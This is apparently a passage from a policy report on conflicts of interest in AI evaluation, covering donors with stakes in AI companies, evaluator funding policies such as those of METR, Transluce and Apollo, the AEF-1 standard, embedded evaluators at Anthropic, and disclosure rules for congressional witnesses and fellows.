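A legislature could partly avoid this problem by inviting staff from another country's institute. A British scientist doesn't answer to the US government, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could act as an "honest broker" because it isn't one of the two AI superpowers. British ministers would still have a say in whether she could attend, and after the events of September they might not want her to criticise the US government.

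The institutes in the international network have also begun to discuss how much evaluators should reveal. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be clear about the purpose and method of each test but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards. A committee could ask any institute to do the same and to list the tests whose results it is withholding.

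## Nonprofits whose donors hold stakes in AI companies

A nonprofit researcher can tell a committee that the government's AI policy is failing, which a British civil servant could not say. METR, Transluce and similar groups choose their own questions, and METR has seen internal company evidence that most professors will never see. Lawmakers may soon give such groups an official role. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits by outside evaluators. But many of these groups depend on donations, and some of their donors own part of an AI company or work for one.

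### How AI wealth reaches researchers

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give money away mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, recommends the foundation's grants and has long been one of the largest funders of AI safety research. When Anthropic's value rises, the foundation can have more to give, and some of that money may pay researchers who have never dealt with Anthropic.

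Moskovitz no longer seems to own all of these shares himself. Forbes reported in 2025 that he had moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic who posted what he called an audit on X, wrote that the shares were in Good Ventures Foundation and made up most of its portfolio. He wrote that they had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, though the larger figure is his own. The foundation's tax return should eventually settle the matter, because American private foundations have to list their investments every year on a public form, the 990-PF, which can appear almost a year after the period it covers.

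Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, led Anthropic's 2021 funding round and had earlier invested in DeepMind. He provides most of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes. Several recommenders rate applications, and the fund combines their ratings into proposed grants, but the donors decide what to pay. METR lists the fund's recommendations among its sources of income. It is less clear who holds Tallinn's Anthropic shares now, or how many he has kept. Ownership matters because Tallinn could spend the profit from any shares he still owns himself, whereas Moskovitz can't take back shares that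 he has given to a charity.

Some AI company employees give directly to evaluators. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and builds tools for examining them, received 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The donors attached no conditions to the money, and Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves.

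The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that controls OpenAI. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation kept about 26 per cent of the business, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and the power to appoint the company's directors. It promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against risks from AI. Holding the shares in a charity does little to make the foundation independent of OpenAI, because largely the same people sit on both boards. Transluce counts the foundation as an AI developer for this reason. A researcher with a grant from the foundation should therefore disclose it as funding from an AI company.

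### What Anthropic's flotation changes

Anthropic's shares used to be hard to sell or value. On November 19, 2026, the company went public at $83 a share and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The price rose 17 per cent that day, so a foundation with ten million shares would have gained about $140 million. American private foundations have to give away roughly 5 per cent of their assets each year, so if the price held, this foundation would have to give away about $7 million more a year.

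The founders' own giving could be much larger. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all the co-founders had pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. At the first-day price, every 1 per cent of Anthropic that the founders own is worth $17.5 billion, of which they would give away $14 billion. For comparison, Open Philanthropy directed a little over $4 billion in grants to all its causes in the decade or so before it changed its name. Nobody knows how much of the founders' money will go to research on AI, but even a small part would make Anthropic shares a main source of income for the field.

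Rules about gifts from "employees" will not cover some of the money from donors with stakes in AI companies. Transluce defines a developer employee as someone who worked for the company at the time of the gift. If a researcher left Anthropic with $20 million in shares and gave Transluce $2 million a month later, her gift would not count towards the percentage Transluce publishes, even though she would still gain if Anthropic did well. METR's ban on gifts from frontier-company employees has the same gap, unless METR applies it more widely than its wording requires. Transluce's figure of 38 per cent for both companies is therefore a minimum for money linked to them.

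Going public won't reveal most donors' stakes either. American law requires shareholders to identify themselves once they own more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares. At a company valuation of $1.75 trillion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth more than $87 billion, over ten times Bass's figure for Good Ventures.

However, donors can now end the tie by selling their shares. Early investors and staff usually have to wait some months to sell after a company goes public. Once that period ends, a foundation can sell its Anthropic shares and put the money in a diversified fund. If it still keeps most of its wealth in one AI company, it can no longer give a lack of buyers as the reason.

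### Whether a donor's stake compromises a grantee

The case against this kind of funding has three premises: the donor gains when the AI company does, the donor can influence the groups it funds, and their publications can help or hurt the company. If all three are true, a funded researcher has a reason to soften criticism of the company.

Once Moskovitz has given shares to charity, a higher price doesn't make him richer, but it does give the foundation more to spend. On Bass's figures, 5 per cent of the stake would have been $25 million a year in early 2025 and $385 million by the following year. Everyone who hopes for a grant therefore has a small interest in Anthropic's success.

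For any one group, that interest is probably very small. If an evaluator's report lowered Anthropic's share price by 1 per cent, the same numbers imply that the foundation's yearly grants would fall by about $4 million, spread over many organisations and causes. A group that received 1 per cent of the grants would lose less than $40,000. It is hard to believe researchers would soften a finding for that amount. The worry is more serious if, as Bass sees it, they fear that a whole field would lose its funding if Anthropic collapsed, though few reports could do that much damage.

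Donors' influence over grantees probably matters more than the share price. Bass describes METR as "on Anthropic's payroll", which is wrong if taken literally, because METR has accepted no funding from AI companies. Its published list of donors does not include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, but it does include Schmidt Sciences, a charity of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who invested in Anthropic's 2021 round. METR also receives money from pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, which combine gifts from several donors, and it could be linked to Good Ventures through one of them. But METR has many sources of income, and losing any one of them would probably not close it.

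Donors can also shape a field by choosing which people to support, even if they don't ask for any particular result. Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the research on undisclosed company ties in social media studies, made this case against the evaluators in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). The paper traced links between AI companies, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of 12 organisations. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a possible threat to humanity.

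The same people often work for several organisations in this network. Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI, CSET and Longview Philanthropy. CSET, the Georgetown centre that estimated the number of AI professors, started with a large Open Philanthropy grant. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss data, used to work for Open Philanthropy. In a field this small, someone who annoys a donor may worry about losing job opportunities as well as grants.

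Bak-Coleman's map has the same weakness as Abdalla and Abdalla's count of professors. It records links but not their effects. Some of those links reflect shared belief, which the National Academies treat separately from a conflict of interest. A donor who thinks AI is dangerous will naturally fund people who agree. Lawmakers should know about these shared beliefs when they choose witnesses, but the beliefs don't give those witnesses a financial reason to protect Anthropic.

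There is also some direct evidence on whether funded groups are lenient toward the company. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems doing AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and question wording, and said that it is hard to get accurate answers from surveys of this kind. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked a way research could speed up substantially.

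METR criticized Anthropic again on November 5, two weeks before the flotation, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the company's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The timing suggests that METR was not trying to protect Anthropic's share price.

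These findings count against the accusation that METR is a captive of Anthropic, though they don't settle it. The finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research might alarm a safety regulator but lead an investor to buy more shares. METR also agreed with Anthropic on the most important question, whether the risk was low. It may have been right, but readers can't compare its published reviews with any criticisms it decided to leave out.

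Other critics accuse the same donors of the opposite bias, saying they pay researchers to exaggerate the dangers of AI so that governments will regulate it. Tallinn signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, which would have applied to Anthropic too. An investor who cared only about his shares would be unlikely to sign it. Donors like him also fund fellows in Congress and training for journalists, so their views can reach the public in several ways.

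Bass thinks that METR can't risk harming Anthropic and that the wider network profits by spreading fear of AI, so he can accuse METR of fearmongering if it finds a danger and of protecting Anthropic if it doesn't. But one version of his theory, in which the network wants strict rules that only Anthropic could comfortably meet, could be tested. If it were true, METR would describe AI in general as dangerous but treat Anthropic more kindly than its rivals. Someone could check this by comparing METR's reviews of several companies, provided METR had similar access to each.

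A group that depends heavily on one donor with a large stake in an AI company has a conflict of interest when it assesses that company, whether or not the tie has changed a finding. METR's conflict seems much weaker because it has many donors. Anthropic's control over METR's access to information is probably a greater threat to METR's independence.

### Groups with other backers

A committee that wants to avoid these donors could ask the AI Now Institute or DAIR, which get much of their money from large general foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. These foundations' fortunes long predate modern AI, and they spend most of their money on other causes. Their grantees worry more about jobs, surveillance and the power of large companies than about losing control of AI, so they also give lawmakers a different view of which problems matter.

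Such foundations do have some AI holdings. The Ford Foundation bought some of the Anthropic shares that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold in 2024. The purchase was tiny compared with its endowment of many billions of dollars, so its position is very different from that of a donor whose fortune is concentrated in one AI company. Most other large foundations own some Microsoft, Google or Nvidia shares through ordinary funds, and they will own some Anthropic shares too as funds that track the stock market add them. As with an adviser's index fund, holdings this small are unlikely to matter.

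AI Now avoids company money, but Kate Crawford worked for Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker for Google when they co-founded it. Whittaker later left Google after helping to organise a staff protest, so working there did not make her a reliable ally of the company.

AI Now and DAIR are less useful for questions about what an unreleased model can do, because they mostly study AI's effects on society and the companies' economic power and do not run pre-release tests like those of METR and Apollo Research. They can still testify at most hearings, since an expert can understand a company's market power without seeing inside its models. But a committee that needs someone to dispute a company's internal test results will probably have to ask an evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research.

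### What evaluators accept

Evaluators disagree about which money is safe to take. The table compares three of them.

| Evaluator | Money from AI companies | Gifts from company staff | Its own staff's financial interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Has accepted none | Refuses gifts from frontier-company employees | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest |
| Transluce | Allows it with disclosure, but received none in 2025 | Accepts them: 38% of 2025 revenue | Recuses anyone with a significant interest in the company under test |
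| Apollo Research | Generally charges market rates for its work | Has no rule in its published norms | Recuses anyone with a financial interest in the company under test |

METR's rule on gifts is the strictest, though it once accepted donations from frontier-company staff. Someone looking only for company money would miss its other ties. Companies give METR a "significant" number of free tokens, which let it run their models without paying. It also receives money from the UK AI Security Institute and has a contract with the EU AI Office. These government ties could make METR a less convincing critic of British or European policy, but they would matter much less if Congress asked it about an American company.

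Transluce's disclosure is unusually precise, and other groups could easily copy it. If one employee owns Anthropic shares, Transluce can give the evaluation to somebody else. But if a third of the organisation's revenue comes from Anthropic's staff, every employee depends on that money to some degree, and recusal can't solve that. These donors may well want tougher scrutiny of their employer, and each can decide separately whether to give, but they would probably still have less to give if the company's shares fell.

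Apollo Research tests AI systems as a paid professional service. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it promises not to accept payment that depends on its findings, or grants or investments from organisations whose systems it tests. Financial auditors work in a similar way. A fee at least makes the relationship obvious, and the evaluator doesn't have to please a donor. But clients can hire another firm next time, so Apollo still has a reason to keep them happy.

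The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes audits of frontier companies. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched it in January 2026. According to Fortune, its early donors included Coefficient Giving, current and former staff of frontier companies below executive level, and an AI insurance company that could gain business if audits became common. Brundage co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous checks that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The insurer has an interest in seeing these proposals adopted, even if it owns no shares in a model developer.

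Epoch AI's experience with FrontierMath shows why disclosure has to come early. Epoch AI released this set of very difficult mathematics problems in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch AI did not say so publicly until December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2 per cent. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI had access to most of them and their solutions.

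Epoch AI explained that its contract had prevented an earlier announcement, and admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open. It said that OpenAI had promised orally not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 of them. When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10 per cent. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, since the released model differed from the one announced and Epoch AI had changed the set of problems. But for six weeks, anyone who quoted Epoch AI as an independent judge of OpenAI's models couldn't have known that OpenAI was paying for the test.

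### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to agree on common rules. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard that covers evaluators' independence, access to models and openness about their work. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, as first author and also includes Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio, which tests AI for biological risks. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) also credits its staff with contributing. The people who wrote the standard therefore work for organisations that will be judged against it. This is common when a new profession writes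 its first rules, but it is a reason to have outsiders check them.

Three of its requirements deal with money and conflicts of interest. Section 2.2 bars the company under test from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. Section 2.4 requires it to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A checklist for finding them includes whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. The evaluator must also disclose any equity that a competitor holds in it.

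If an AI company owned most of an evaluator, having that evaluator test the company's newest model would break section 2.2. If a rival owned a small stake instead, the evaluator could run the test but would have to disclose the stake under section 2.4. If one of the testers had a part-time job at the company, the checklist should reveal it. Each of these ties exists at the time of the test and is fairly easy to document.

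In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) noted that the standard runs to about 19 pages, whereas medical journal editors fit their policy on roughly one, and that it ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest. To show what the rules would miss, he imagined an evaluator called Andy who used to work for an AI company. Andy gives his shares to his sister, sets up an evaluation group with money from his father's charity, and accepts a job offer from the company while testing its model. No specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this.

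The question about employment covers only current employees of the company, so it misses someone who left last month or has just finished a consulting contract. *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal, requires authors to declare relevant interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, was listed as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that tested the same model. Readers should have known about the earlier work, though it doesn't mean the report was unfair and may even have made the researcher better at the job.

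The question also doesn't cover job talks. According to Bak-Coleman, someone who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic before the flotation was discussing a job with the company, but METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. He cites the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have told its readers more than the checklist required, but the possible job was still a conflict of interest.

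Competitors' stakes are harder to judge. Section 2.2 bars control by the company under test but not by its rivals. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as one of its outside assessors in November 2026. Under section 2.4, Goodfire would have to disclose the stake if Anthropic still held it. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

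It is unclear which way such a stake would push an assessment. Goodfire might be harsh on OpenAI to help its investor, or gentle to keep a new client. In the FDA votes, money from a competitor did not have the expected effect. Two leading American heart organisations let guideline panel members with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman also thinks that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. Transluce's own policy covers shares held by an employee's spouse or dependants, but not by a sibling or close friend. METR has admitted that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and it has shared an office building with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) praised METR for its candour but argued that similar ties would disqualify an accountant from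 auditing a company. Friendships are difficult to regulate in such a small field, but an evaluator could reasonably ask its staff about housemates and partners.

AEF-1 doesn't adequately address the influence of future access either. An evaluator that hopes to test a company's next model can be influenced without any threat. Changing the checklist would not fix this, because the company decides whom to invite back. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a property of the whole arrangement, including who controls the models, computing power and money. It recommends written access terms lasting several years. Under such terms, a company could not simply shut out an evaluator after one bad report.

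Bak-Coleman's last complaint is that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. He expects people to reply that some donors have moved their shares to charitable vehicles, but he thinks this doesn't resolve the problem, because the public has to trust the evaluators whatever their donors intend. He also applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after learning the full details of a conflict. He argues that few people would call a group that inspected oil companies independent if BP and Shell shareholders paid for it.

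People involved in AEF-1 responded to his first post by sending him the standard. Section 2.4 covers potential conflicts in general, so it can fairly be argued that an honest evaluator would disclose Andy's job offer even without a question about it, and METR seems to have behaved this way. Specific questions would still help, because people are bad at recognising their own conflicts, as the surveys of doctors showed, and a checklist is most useful for the conflicts they would rather not notice. Questions about the past four years, job talks and large donors' AI holdings would add perhaps a page.

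### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that each frontier company let a team of outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He suggested METR as one possible evaluator. On September 18 AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations thought such a scheme needed. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of claims about the technology. Transluce later put their number at more than 200.

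It would be easy to take the letter as an admission that experts lack the means to check whether AI is safe, but the signatories do not say that. They welcome the companies' offers and list five conditions for making the evaluations credible:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the companies and have full editorial control. No frontier company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
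2. Each company should admit several organisations with different views and skills, and let them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings. Companies may remove sensitive information, but only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as security or intellectual property.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that will continue if they reach them.
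5. Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar work can see, and be able to talk to staff in private.

The funding condition addresses the core of the problem with access and money, but the signatories don't say where secure funding would come from. One possible source is a pool that all the companies pay into. The signatories also ask evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, but don't mention donors who hold AI shares. Some signatories run organisations that hope to do this work, so they have an interest in its growth, although the conditions would restrict them as well as the companies.

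Gyges had rejected the plan two days earlier. He argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR had. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the officials who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator. This seems the strongest objection to the plan, and it would apply even if METR's donors were neutral.

Anthropic's terms improved during the autumn, at least as written. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement. They saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of their review, but it made no redactions. METR made small changes after comments from Anthropic but kept its conclusions.

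Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also sets out the company's own test of independence, which is that evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Accenture sells AI services to other businesses, so it could have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading AI company.

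METR published a heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research speed on November 5. By then, Anthropic no longer had a veto over everything METR wrote, but it could still remove non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say that Anthropic had removed this evidence and whether its own conclusions depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

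The intellectual property exception in the September letter would probably allow many of these redactions, but the signatories also wanted a time limit. If Anthropic set a date for releasing the evidence, researchers without METR's access could check whether METR had judged it fairly. Until Anthropic releases it, they have to rely on the judgment of METR, whose team included someone who was talking to Anthropic about a job.

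## How legislatures get technical advice

A committee that wants to know how quickly AI is speeding up Anthropic's research could call METR, Anthropic, or a professor who has seen none of the confidential evidence. Witnesses need an invitation to testify to Congress, so the members and staff who write the invitations decide which of these experts the public hears. Lawmakers also get private advice from fellows paid by outside donors and from a few scientists employed by Congress.

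### How committees choose witnesses

Committee staff look for possible witnesses and often interview them before the chair invites anyone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they are free to invite only witnesses who agree with each other. In both the Senate and the House, the minority party can insist on calling its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. Senators rarely invoke the rule formally, because the two parties usually work out a witness list together.

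Letting each party pick witnesses balances Republicans and Democrats, but not necessarily experts with and without company ties. Each party could pick a witness who owns AI shares, and the list would still look fair. Staff who have interviewed a witness also know roughly what she will say, so the public may learn more about the committee's position from a hearing than the committee learns about AI.

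The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, gives an example from climate science in its 2023 report *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress*. In 2017 a House science subcommittee called three witnesses who disputed the scientific consensus on climate change. A Democratic staff member recalled that the Democrats decided to respond by inviting "the loudest and most prolific person we can think of".

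Companies also get invited to testify more easily. The Brennan Center cites the political scientist Kevin Leyden, who found that groups that can afford their own lobbyists in Washington are the most likely to testify. Most university professors have nobody there to bring them to a committee's attention.

### What witnesses must disclose

The House of Representatives has a disclosure rule called Truth in Testimony, described in the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). Witnesses from outside government must supply a CV and list any federal grants or contracts, and any money from foreign governments, that they or the organisations they represent have received in the past 36 months, if the money relates to the hearing's subject. Since 2021 they have also had to say whether they are directors, officers, advisers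 or other fiduciaries of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The committee should publish their answers a day before the hearing if it can, and no later than a day after.

The rule is mostly about government money, so it misses many of the ties that matter in AI.

| Tie to an AI company | What the House rule requires |
|---|---|
| Salary | The CV should show the employer, but not the amount |
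| Board seat or advisory role | Disclosure |
| Shares | Nothing |
| Research grant | Nothing, though the CV may mention it |
| Model access or computing credits | Nothing |
| Job application or offer | Nothing |
| Donors to the witness's employer | Nothing, unless the donor is a government |

Under the disclosure rule for hearing witnesses, a professor with $50,000 from the National Science Foundation and $500,000 from OpenAI for the same study of language models would have to report the exact amount of the NSF grant but could leave out the OpenAI money. A witness representing METR at a hearing on AI testing would have to report its money from the UK AI Security Institute, because the institute belongs to a foreign government, but not the free tokens that AI companies give it. The rule does cover advisory roles, which were associated with the most lopsided votes on the FDA's committees.

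Even the rule on government money has been easy to avoid. For *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, examined witnesses' disclosure forms from three House committees between 2016 and 2018. Witnesses decided for themselves which funding was "related" to a hearing. None of those from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, reported any relevant foreign money, although the United Arab Emirates alone had given the Council at least $1 million in 2017. At the Armed Services Committee, about 77 per cent of witnesses from outside government had no public form.

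POGO also found that a witness invited as an individual did not have to report her employer's funding. Witnesses from the Brookings Institution said they spoke only for themselves, though committees almost always introduced them by their Brookings titles. Brookings linked to its donor list anyway. The current rule still covers only an organisation that the witness "represents", and she must tick either "Self" or "Organization" on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*.

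In November 2021 Jim Banks, then a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution to close this gap. It would have made witnesses list their employers' foreign government donors even when they testified as individuals, according to Axios' *First look* (2021). It would not have made them disclose a grant from Google. The bill tracker Legilist shows that the resolution got no further than the House Rules Committee.

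Committee members can ask witnesses about private funding without waiting for a new rule. In January 2021 The American Prospect reported on 622 outside witnesses who had appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee over four years. Of these, 237 worked for think tanks, and fewer than 30 per cent of that group came from think tanks that fully disclosed their donors. Ben Freeman of the Center for International Policy suggested that members begin by asking the other think tank witnesses, under oath, for a list of their think tanks' donors.

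The Senate had no equivalent of the House rule when POGO reviewed it, and the Congressional Research Service's 2026 guide to arranging Senate witnesses doesn't mention one. The gap matters less for chief executives, whose ties are clear from their job titles, than for professors and think tank researchers, whose titles suggest they have none.

The UK Parliament requires more disclosure from its advisers than from its witnesses. A select committee can appoint a specialist adviser, often a professor, to suggest questions and comment on the draft report. Advisers must declare their relevant interests, which the committee publishes. Witnesses have no standard disclosure form like the US House's. A committee can ask them to state their interests, but practice varies. Stricter rules for advisers seem sensible, because an adviser works in private and sees the draft, while a witness gives evidence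 in public, where other witnesses can contradict it. The US House's form covers witnesses but not the outside-funded fellows who may write the questions.

### Who testified at three AI hearings

Political scientists have classified the affiliations of more than 750,000 people who testified to Congress between 1960 and 2018. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for AI hearings in general. Leach (2026) comes closest in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, a study of six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and argues that they helped make stricter kinds of regulation look impractical or even un-American.

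The list of 21 witnesses looks more mixed than that. Nine worked for technology companies at the time, from OpenAI and Microsoft to small firms that detect deepfakes. Six held university posts, and three represented publishers or broadcasters. As with professors' funding, the number with company ties depends on how far back the count goes. Including people who had previously worked for a technology company or sat on its board raises it to at least 12.

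Three other hearings show how much a witness list can vary. They are too few to show who usually testifies.

On May 8, 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". All four witnesses were company executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that they urged senators to take a hands-off approach. Their companies also did business with one another. Su told the committee that AMD had "deep partnerships with Microsoft and OpenAI", and Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI.

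These witnesses were well qualified to discuss chip supplies and electricity, which were a large part of the hearing, but not to judge the cost of regulating their own industry. Altman said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. Senators could challenge him, but none of the witnesses had tested his models from outside the company or had much reason to disagree.

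Two weeks later, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee discussed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The official record, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), shows that it heard from Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, and Marc Bhargava of the investment firm General Catalyst. None of them worked for a frontier AI company, but General Catalyst had joined an Anthropic funding round that March. The House rule would not have required Bhargava to disclose the investment. Kak's institute, by contrast, takes no company money.

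None of the four came from an organisation that tests frontier models either. That probably mattered little, because whether Congress should overrule the states is mainly a legal and political question. The subcommittee also accepted more than 30 letters, statements and articles for the record, including some from technology trade groups, consumer organisations and state officials. Truth in Testimony applies only to witnesses, so the people and groups who wrote these documents did not have to report their funding.

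Tech Policy Press' *Joint Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth* gives the transcript of the Joint Economic Committee's hearing of June 4, 2024. The four witnesses included a director from Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear weapons research for the US government, and researchers from the American Enterprise Institute and R Street. The Sandia witness knew about very large computers from running them, and had ties to the government rather than to a company.

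The R Street researcher was Thierer again. R Street says he testified at three House hearings on AI within three months of 2025. In September, he was one of three Republican witnesses who told a House Judiciary subcommittee that federal law should override state AI rules, according to the law firm Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025). An experienced witness is easy to schedule and understands what members need, but each time a committee calls one back, it hears from one fewer new person.

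### Fellows in congressional offices

Lawmakers get much of their advice from people in their own offices. Some of these people are congressional fellows, specialists whom an outside organisation pays to work for a member or committee, usually for a year or two. They may brief members and help draft bills.

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described more than a dozen AI fellows working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped set up in 2022. Three senators at the centre of AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another, Richard Blumenthal, was proposing to license AI companies and had a fellow who came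 straight from OpenAI.

Tim Stretton of POGO told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest. He called Horizon's programme a conflict of interest, given Open Philanthropy's links to OpenAI and Anthropic. Other critics were less concerned about the funding than about the fellows' beliefs, which they feared would direct Congress towards distant catastrophes and away from present harms such as biased software.

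Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing them. Heinrich's office said that the senator made the decisions and senior aides supervised the fellow. However, Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, it said that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview.

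Zwetsloot described Horizon's placement process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training, then talk to offices that might host them. If a fellow and an office choose each other, Horizon pays the salary, which was $105,000 a year for most fellows. Horizon said it refused money from donors who wanted the fellowship to produce a particular policy.

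That is a reasonable answer to the charge that a billionaire can plant an aide in a senator's office, but it doesn't address the donor's choice of subject. Even if senators wanted the help, they did not decide which subjects it would cover. Most of Horizon's fellows specialised in AI or biotechnology, so Open Philanthropy's money gave Congress more help with the two technologies that worried Open Philanthropy most.

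Horizon still depended heavily on the same donors after it became independent. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported in late 2025 that Good Ventures had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That is more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as a separate organisation. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones, which suggests it does not serve only one party.

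One of the Republicans was Jim Banks, by then a senator, who had tried to tighten the House disclosure rule. In August 2025 he introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips, a cause similar to one many effective altruists support. His office did not say whether its Horizon fellow had worked on the bill. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows disagreed among themselves about export controls. In June 2026, Transformer still listed Horizon among the programmes that place technology experts in Congress.

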